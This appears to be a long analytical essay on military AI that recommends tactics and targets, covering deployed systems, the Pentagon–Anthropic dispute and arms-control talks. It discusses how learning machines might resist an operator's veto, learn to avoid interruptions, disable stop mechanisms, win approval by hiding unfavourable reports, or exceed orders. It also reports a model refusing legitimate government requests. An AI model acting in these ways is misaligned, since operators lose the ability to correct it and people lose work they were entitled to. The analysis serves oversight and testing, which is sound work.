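The left side is the value of deferring to a perfect judge, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. Deferring is therefore never worse than either choice, and it is better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

The fallible judge in the table blocks a fifth of the good actions and allows a fifth of the bad ones. Deferring is still worth more than acting, and with these numbers it would be until the judge was wrong about 46 per cent of the time. Delay is a greater danger than the judge's errors. If waiting lowers the payoff by more than 3.4, the machine does better by acting than by deferring to this judge. With a perfect judge the limit is 6, so the machine would still defer if waiting lowered the payoff by 5. The machine therefore has more reason to defer when the operator is faster and better informed.

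The machine's confidence also matters. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action being good, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring to the fallible judge is worth only 6.8, even when waiting carries no penalty. If that confidence is justified, acting is the right choice. But if the machine was trained on one war and is now used in another, where the true probability is still 0.7, acting yields an average of 1 and deferring would yield 4.4. An overconfident machine therefore stops deferring when it most needs correction, and this may well happen after a distribution shift that it has not detected.

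Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result also depends on the machine trying to serve the person and being uncertain about what the person wants. The learner that earns ten points per engagement meets neither condition. Its payoff is fixed, and a veto gives it no information about that payoff, so it only loses points by deferring. The game describes how one might build a machine that accepts control, but it does not show that existing tactical learners do.

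A critic could also object that a machine may influence the operator's judgment. If the machine chooses what the operator sees, it might get approval by leaving out the doubtful scouting report, and it would then learn very little from the approval. The game doesn't account for this. It also assumes that only one person's preferences matter, while in a war the operator, the commander and the government may want different things.

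### Learning without learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines a narrower problem. If people repeatedly interrupt a system during training, it may learn something from the interruptions that nobody meant to teach. In the paper's example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It often rains, and then people have to stop the robot and bring it back in. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its owners wanted it to carry boxes whenever it could.

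Suppose sorting inside is worth 6 and going outside to carry a box is worth 10 if nobody interferes. People interrupt half of the trips, and those earn nothing. A learner that values going outside by what happens afterwards estimates an average of 5, so it stays inside. A learner that values it by the best action available next estimates 10, so it goes out. Its estimate leaves out the interruptions because it would not have chosen to be carried back in.

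Two standard methods of reinforcement learning differ in how interruptions affect what they learn. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the next action actually taken. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning still converges on the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Sarsa does not, but they showed how to modify it to do so.

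SAMUEL seems closer to Sarsa in this respect, because it rated its rules and plans by the payoffs they actually received. If an instructor had taken over the controls during training, those payoffs would have included the effects of the instructor's flying. Over many generations, SAMUEL might have favoured plans that happened to be interrupted less often.

The proof has limits that matter for weapons. It covers only what the learner converges on after trying every option many times, so it guarantees nothing about a particular engagement before then. It also assumes that the interruption works, so it does not cover a learner that can disable the mechanism. Finally, a learner that ignores interruptions does not learn from them. If an operator stops an attack because the target is a hospital, the program should learn to avoid hospitals, but someone has to teach it that separately by changing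 the payoff.

### How much the machine is able to do

Whether a machine can act against an order also depends on which actions its designers gave it. SAMUEL could choose among nine turning rates, and no amount of training would have let it write a message or enter another computer. A program that learns to fly intercepts has a similarly narrow set of actions, though it can still choose badly among them.

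A language-model agent has far more options. It uses a language model to plan a task and carries it out with tools, such as the ability to write and run code. If it can write new programs and run them on any system it can reach, its designers cannot list in advance everything it might do. It could exceed its orders because they were vague, or because it wrongly treated everything within reach as part of its task. Going beyond orders in this way differs from continuing after an order to stop, but commanders would still have to worry about an agent that misunderstood which targets it was allowed to attack.

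A language model that only drafts courses of action for a staff lies in between. It cannot launch an attack itself, but it can recommend one outside the commander's orders, and the staff may not notice. If developers also let it send orders or control aircraft, it could carry out that attack itself. Telling it which targets are off limits would not be enough, because it might misunderstand the instruction. The developers would need a separate mechanism, outside the model's control, that blocks any attack the commander has not approved.

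## How much do the systems now in use leave to people?

Most of the military AI now in use identifies objects, ranks possible targets or summarises text. Much less of it recommends tactics, and there is little public evidence that any deployed system learns tactics from the results of past engagements. An officer reviewing a proposed target has to establish facts, such as whether a vehicle is a tank and who is near it, while one reviewing a proposed tactic has to judge how a fight would go.

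### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to label objects in drone footage. The data-analysis company Palantir has since turned it into a command-and-control platform. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes the platform, which combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones and radar. Image-recognition software, trained on millions of labelled pictures, puts yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. An "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" then proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target.

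Maven's recommender, which matches weapons to targets, is the part of the system closest to tactical advice, although such matching is only a small part of a tactic. Tom's Hardware mentions training data only for the image recognition. The recommender may have learned from earlier strikes, or it may follow rules that people wrote.

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The US military has also said that humans make the final decisions in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Neither statement gives the length of a typical review. After demonstrating Maven, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley,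 said that the same work "literally took hours" when the project started.

Published figures allow only a rough estimate of how much time people have for each target. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Using Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each.

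But Maven may rarely run at that rate. It reportedly helped US forces process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If twenty people had worked the full 24 hours, they would have had about 29 minutes per target. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, so the real time per target could fall outside this range.

Maven has spread quickly. Tom's Hardware reported that it had more than 20,000 active users in the spring of 2026, and by September a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), though the two counts may define a user differently. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is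 becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A single system is easier to use, but an officer who doubts what it shows may have fewer independent systems to check it against.

### Language models that look for targets

Until autumn 2026 Maven also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Sources told the BBC that analysts used Maven to go through satellite pictures and drone footage, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Claude and other language models then helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

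A commander who reads in a summary that analysts found a headquarters in a building may never see the photograph behind that conclusion, and so may miss a mistake that the photograph would reveal.

In November 2026 the evaluation firm Vals AI published a test of how well commercial language models pick out military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that in computer-generated battlefield scenes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several companies' models also wrongly marked surrendering soldiers.

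The researchers also used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of its responses, twice the rate of any other company's model, while OpenAI's three models never marked it. US missiles reportedly hit this school on the first day of the war and killed more than 150 people, mostly schoolchildren. The test is not evidence that a language model had any part in that strike. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

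Vals tested the models without an operator or other intelligence, so the 69 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often a staff using Maven would make this mistake. But the models disagreed sharply about the same photographs, so the choice of model can determine which errors reach the operator.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two systems that propose targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender rates people.

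In November 2023 the Israeli military described Gospel on its website as a way to produce targets quickly. It said an analyst compares the machine's recommendation with their own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, had said earlier that year that a machine generated 100 targets a day, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

There are conflicting accounts of Lavender. *'Lavender'*, an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, then scored other people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. The officers said a check had found errors in about 10 per cent of cases, and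 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, but confirming that someone is a man is almost no evidence that he is a militant. A longer review would not help much unless it included evidence that the score had left out.

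The military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial that the system makes predictions contradicts the officers' account. The statement about the rules does not by itself refute that account, because officers could have spent 20 seconds on an examination even with such a rule in place.

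Later reporting supports the broader claim that Israeli analysts used AI in targeting, but no public inquiry appears to have settled the dispute over Lavender's error rate or the reported 20-second reviews. In *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war*, the Associated Press (2025) interviewed an intelligence officer who had found a list of about 1,000 names attached to several people's files as incriminating evidence. The list was titled "finals" and named students taking an exam. The officer caught the error by reading the document, which takes longer than checking a score.

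### Ukraine's software and drones

Ukraine's DELTA system collects battle data and shows units a shared picture of the battlefield. Its image recognition finds and labels objects in video, while commanders and drone crews decide what to attack. The two models mentioned earlier, for predicting Russian drone attacks and planning artillery operations, come closer to learning tactics, but little about them is public.

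With some Ukrainian attack drones, the pilot flies towards a target and selects it on the video screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone through its final approach, which pilots used to do by hand. It can do this even after jamming has cut the radio link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) reports that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the middle of each range, this would mean about seven drones per hit without the guidance and between one and two with it.

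The software recognises and follows an object that a person has chosen, so it makes no tactical decision, but the pilot has little time to reverse the choice. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link still works, a pilot who sees a civilian in that time may be able to turn the drone away. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't turn it away, and probably won't see the civilian either because the video has stopped.

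The guidance therefore makes the drone more accurate and the decision to attack harder to reverse. Without it, a jammed drone would probably miss, although it could still crash into something else.

### What can be shown of Chinese work

Public evidence from China consists mainly of research papers, patents, purchase notices and exhibitions. These show what researchers and buyers want, but rarely whether a unit uses a product or who approves its output.

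*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Reuters, 2025) describes a planning program from Xi'an Technological University built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The researchers said it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. That is less than five milliseconds per scenario, so the program presumably scored variations of a situation rather than writing a full plan for each. The claim is about speed and is not evidence that the assessments were right or that a commander has used them.

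Reuters also describes an unmanned support vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco exhibited in 2025. Norinco said it used DeepSeek. The exhibition is evidence that the vehicle exists, but weaker evidence that it can fight.

### Who approves what

| System | Learned from | Output | Who approves | Time for approval | Status of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | labelled images | potential targets, and a weapon for each | a person, according to Palantir | not public | official in outline; speeds from officials and the press |
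| Gospel | not public in detail | structures to attack | an analyst, according to the military | not public | existence official; details reported |
| Lavender | data on known militants, according to officers | a score for each person | an officer | often 20 seconds, according to officers | disputed |
| DELTA | annotated drone footage | a shared picture with marked objects | commanders and crews | not public | mostly official |
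| Ukrainian guided drones | images of likely targets | steering in the final approach | the pilot who selects the target | seconds to cancel, or none without a link | reported |
| Xi'an planning program | a general language model's training text | assessments of battle scenarios | unknown | unknown | researchers' claim; no evidence of use |

Maven, DELTA and the guided drones use machine learning mainly to recognise objects. Lavender, as the officers describe it, learned to sort people, and Gospel produces a list of places. None of these accounts describes a program that tries a tactic, records the result and changes its next recommendation, as SAMUEL did in simulation. Secret systems may do this, and Maven's weapon recommender could be a modest example.

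Claude did not learn from the operations in which people used it, either. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic can change its behaviour only by training a replacement, and cannot see what the Pentagon's users type. A language model's knowledge of tactics comes mostly from text such as histories and manuals, rather than from a record of each tactic and its result.

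The US wants more systems that learn from simulated fights. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation and feed the results back into development and operations (Department of War, 2026). Another project, Swarm Forge, is meant to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI. Both are still plans, but they are closer to the early systems that learned tactics than most of what is now in use.

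### Language models as planning advisers

In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project to give planners language-model agents that draft courses of action, compare them and test them in simulations. The company Scale AI leads the project, and the first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The strategy of January 2026 added an "Agent Network" for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

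Much more everyday use may come from GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial language models to the department's 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A staff officer can ask such a model for a plan even if no one designed it to give tactical advice. None of these announcements reports how often the resulting plans were sound.

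War games provide some evidence of what the models recommend, mostly on strategy. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At each turn, a model could choose from a scale of actions from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive under a deadline.

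Payne's study had no human players in the same games, so it cannot show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. A game about a nuclear crisis may also make nuclear moves more likely, since no real cities are at risk. The finding about deadlines is more useful to a planning staff, because an officer who adds "we must decide by dawn" to a request may get a more aggressive plan even though the military situation is the same.

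*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, by Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and colleagues (2025), compared seven older models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

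A staff can check for this by changing the countries' names in a request and seeing whether the advice changes when it shouldn't. Because models differ, switching suppliers could also make the advice more or less aggressive without any officer deciding that it should. These seven models are now out of date, so a staff would have to test the models in use to find the direction of the change.

The Pentagon made such a replacement in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of Claude's advice.

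### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting it on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the second limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to improve reliability.

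The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not set limits beyond the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

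Much of the argument was therefore about who should decide how the model was used. The Pentagon wanted its own commanders to decide, within the law. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but claimed the right to decide what its product was fit for.

"Veto" also means something different here from an operator's veto. According to the California court, Anthropic's usage policy limited the Pentagon only by contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce it. Anthropic could not have stopped a strike in progress. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The court accepted that he based his claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" on this conversation, but found no evidence that the company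 had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and banned military contractors from any commercial activity with it. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the formal designation letter was narrower and applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

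Michael warned in his written justification that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. The company sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the first statute. Anthropic had presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

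On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It did not think the designation required a bad motive. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model after deployment, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's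 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Commanders have reason to share the majority's concern, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests may also refuse a legitimate one. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. But a supplier that removes every trained refusal also removes a possible check on an unlawful order. Neither court decided how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

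The Pentagon missed its August deadline for removing Claude. On 5 October it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Sources told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the study of West Point cadets, said the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play".

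The Pentagon has signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like those it rejected from Anthropic. The exact wording could explain the difference, since a ban that covers only what is already illegal would leave the final decision with the government.

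Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

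## What must be shown before such a system is used?

International humanitarian law, which governs how people fight wars, comes closer than the Anthropic case to answering what a commander must know about a system before relying on it. The courts in that case did not have to decide the question. Humanitarian law places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and they can't fulfil those duties without knowing when their tools are likely to be wrong. However, it sets no minimum accuracy for software.

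### Duties in an attack

An explainer by the Turkish news outlet Anews lists three main duties. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to protect civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less dangerous weapon or tactic, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

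Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties in detail. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept the basic rules as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed.

Suppose a program recommends a flank attack through a village because similar attacks usually succeeded. If its battle records list only forces, terrain and outcomes, the recommendation takes no account of civilians. The officer has to find out who is in the village, estimate the harm, and consider whether another route would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. A program that ranks plans only by their chance of winning can't help with this, and it may discourage the officer from looking for another route by putting the village route first.

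The recommendation itself breaks no rule, because these duties apply to states and people. If the officer follows it, the legal questions are what the officer knew and what feasible checks would have revealed. The officer needs to have seen test results to know which advice to check, such as advice for towns if the program does badly there.

### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine, before anyone uses it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes such reviews as a legal obligation for many states. The United States has its own policy of reviewing weapons. In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), it proposed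 that governments discussing autonomous weapons focus partly on reviews and develop best practices.

Article 36 does not require a state to publish the result of its review or let anyone else check it. The article also does not define how much a weapon must change before it counts as new, which matters for a program that changes every week.

It is also unclear whether the article covers software that recommends tactics. The guidance program in a missile is part of a weapon, but a program that helps a staff compare plans could count as a method of warfare or as office equipment. A sensible test would be how the staff uses the program. If officers normally carry out what it recommends, it affects who gets attacked and how, and a review that ignored it would miss an important part of the method.

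### The Pentagon's directive

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and against what kind of target to activate a weapon that then selects and attacks targets by itself, so a person does not have to approve every attack.

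Most autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before formal development began, and again before any unit received them. Exceptions included supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense could waive the review in urgent cases.

The directive required realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If a system's operating state changed afterwards, for instance through machine learning, it had to be tested again to show that it had kept its safety features and still worked as intended. A weapon that learned during combat would therefore need new tests whenever its behaviour changed, which is impractical during a battle.

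A decision-support system that only drafts courses of action is not a weapon system, so it falls outside the directive. Software inside a weapon may fall under it even if an operator selects every target. The directive called such a weapon semi-autonomous and applied its design and testing rules to it, but normally did not require the senior review. So target-ranking software in a missile launcher could face stricter rules than a headquarters program that recommends a whole battle plan, although the plan may affect many more people.

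The directive is a department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. Any revision since January 2023 would replace these details.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed international rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal.

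The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will draft an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group will recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The conference's president said the result could be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

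ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that states agreed to open formal negotiations. However, the word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report based on the conference's documents. The same report compares the decision with the proposals:

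| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | a non-binding document | first version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | a new protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | a new protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
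| Decision adopted | an instrument whose legal nature remains open | report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

In a 4 November working paper, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if people used them properly.

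Russia took a similar position at a preparatory meeting in September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the Russian delegate as saying that existing law fully applied and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia accepted that people must control these weapons, but wanted each state to choose how. ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main countries that held up the talks, chiefly because they opposed a binding instrument.

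The seven states that proposed a protocol wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations, without another round of discussion first. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

Votes in the UN General Assembly do not require consensus. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Fewer states, about 100, have backed binding rules on a short timetable, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

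The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts all others. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the reasons. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of breaking such rules. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

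The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it is protected again once it returns to civilian use. A weapon that relies on an earlier sighting may hit the bus after it has regained that protection.

Campaigners made similar demands. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a protocol within a year. The three groups warned that autonomous weapons could lead to unlawful killings for which nobody is held accountable.

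The conference endorsed a set of points that the experts had agreed on in September. People should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Where feasible, they should be able to stop or disable the weapon. They should also take measures against biased data and automation bias, and should not transfer responsibility to a machine. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said the experts had mostly restated general principles. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not included in the final text.

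### New rules or existing ones?

Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, so the dispute is about what new rules would add. Because the existing duties are general, two states could agree that an attack needs precautions and still disagree about whether a weapon that misidentifies one target in 50 is good enough. A binding rule could settle some questions in advance. For example, under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, no commander would have to judge whether a machine could recognise surrender in a particular battle. In 1995, the convention's members adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them, and 111 states have joined it.

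The American concern about changing technology is reasonable for detailed requirements such as test methods, which could be out of date within a few years. It is a weaker reason to reject a ban on targeting people, because a wounded soldier needs the same protection whatever technology a weapon uses.

A more serious problem is that a protocol binds only the states that join it. If the main military powers stay out, the states that join will accept limits that their likely opponents do not. A non-binding document might attract more of those powers, but they could ignore it without breaking any new obligation. Binding rules would be clearer and easier to invoke against a state that had accepted them.

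Stop Killer Robots (2026) described a way to begin negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, a conference must take place if a majority of members, currently 65, agrees to a proposal for one. In September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 70 members that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. That would be enough to call a conference, but some of those states may not want to negotiate without the powers that oppose binding rules.

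A new protocol would probably not cover most programs that recommend tactics. The experts' description of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target and the timing, so these talks are not mainly about programs that draft plans for a commander to approve. The commander's duties still apply, but the armed forces largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to test such a program.

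### Testing a program that changes

A test of a learning system is valid only for the version tested. The simplest solution is for developers to stop the system learning, record exactly what that version contains, test it, and let units use only that version. A copy can keep learning in the background, as SAMUEL's designers proposed, but each new version needs its own test and approval before it replaces the old one.

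The record of each version must include everything that affects the advice: the code, the case library, the weights and the hierarchies of similar values. A case-based program may recommend something different after a clerk adds one battle to the library, even if the code has not changed.

A program frozen after approval can become outdated if the enemy changes tactics. Letting it learn in the field keeps it up to date, but then nobody has tested the version in use. After 50 engagements, it may have learned a better way to evade missiles, or it may have learned to treat a decoy as real.

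A force can reduce this delay by running the learning copy alongside the approved version without letting anyone act on the copy's output. The staff records the copy's recommendations and notes where they differ from the approved version's. This reveals some faults early and shows testers where to look, but it does not show how the copy's plans would have turned out, because nobody carried them out.

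Testers also need to check more than the part developers meant to improve, because retraining a neural network on a new missile can change how it responds to an old one. A sound procedure would rerun the standard tests and repeat the situations in which earlier versions failed. It would also add situations the developers have never seen, since the program might otherwise learn to pass the tests without getting better at the task.

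### What 300 trials can show

Suppose a program completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A program that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, chance of completing 300 trials without failure. The chance is smaller if the failure rate is higher. Statisticians therefore say that 300 trials without failure put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

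| Trials | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is low enough depends on how often people use the program and how bad a failure is. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, that rate could mean ten failures an hour. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 coalition sorties. If each trial represented one sortie, a system with that failure rate would have a 98.5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less often than that, testers would need about 61,400 trials without a failure.

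The limit also holds only for the mixture of conditions in the test. If 240 of the 300 trials take place by day and 60 at night, the upper limit for night operations is about 4.9 per cent. If none takes place in snow, the test gives no limit for snow. SAMUEL's minefield plan did worse among 50 mines than among 25, and no number of extra trials among 25 would have revealed how much worse. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has compiled realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons, with legal questions for each, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Testers could use such a collection to look for conditions they have left out.

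The trials must be independent too. If testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, and the program always responds to a scenario in the same way, they have run only ten independent trials. The upper limit is then about 26 per cent. Trials in a simulator also share the simulator's errors, and running more trials does not remove them.

Each updated version gives a developer another chance to pass the tests by luck. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, and releases the first to complete 300 trials without a failure. The chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. The approving body should therefore see the results for every version, including those that failed, and should test the chosen version again on new trials.

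Counting failures works for faults such as sending troops into a protected area or exceeding the commander's orders. It works less well for judging the quality of a tactic, because chance also affects who wins. If a program's plans win 180 of 300 simulated battles, its true success rate in that simulation is probably between 54 and 66 per cent. With that many battles, testers could easily miss an improvement from 55 to 60 per cent after an update. They would need about 1,500 battles with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

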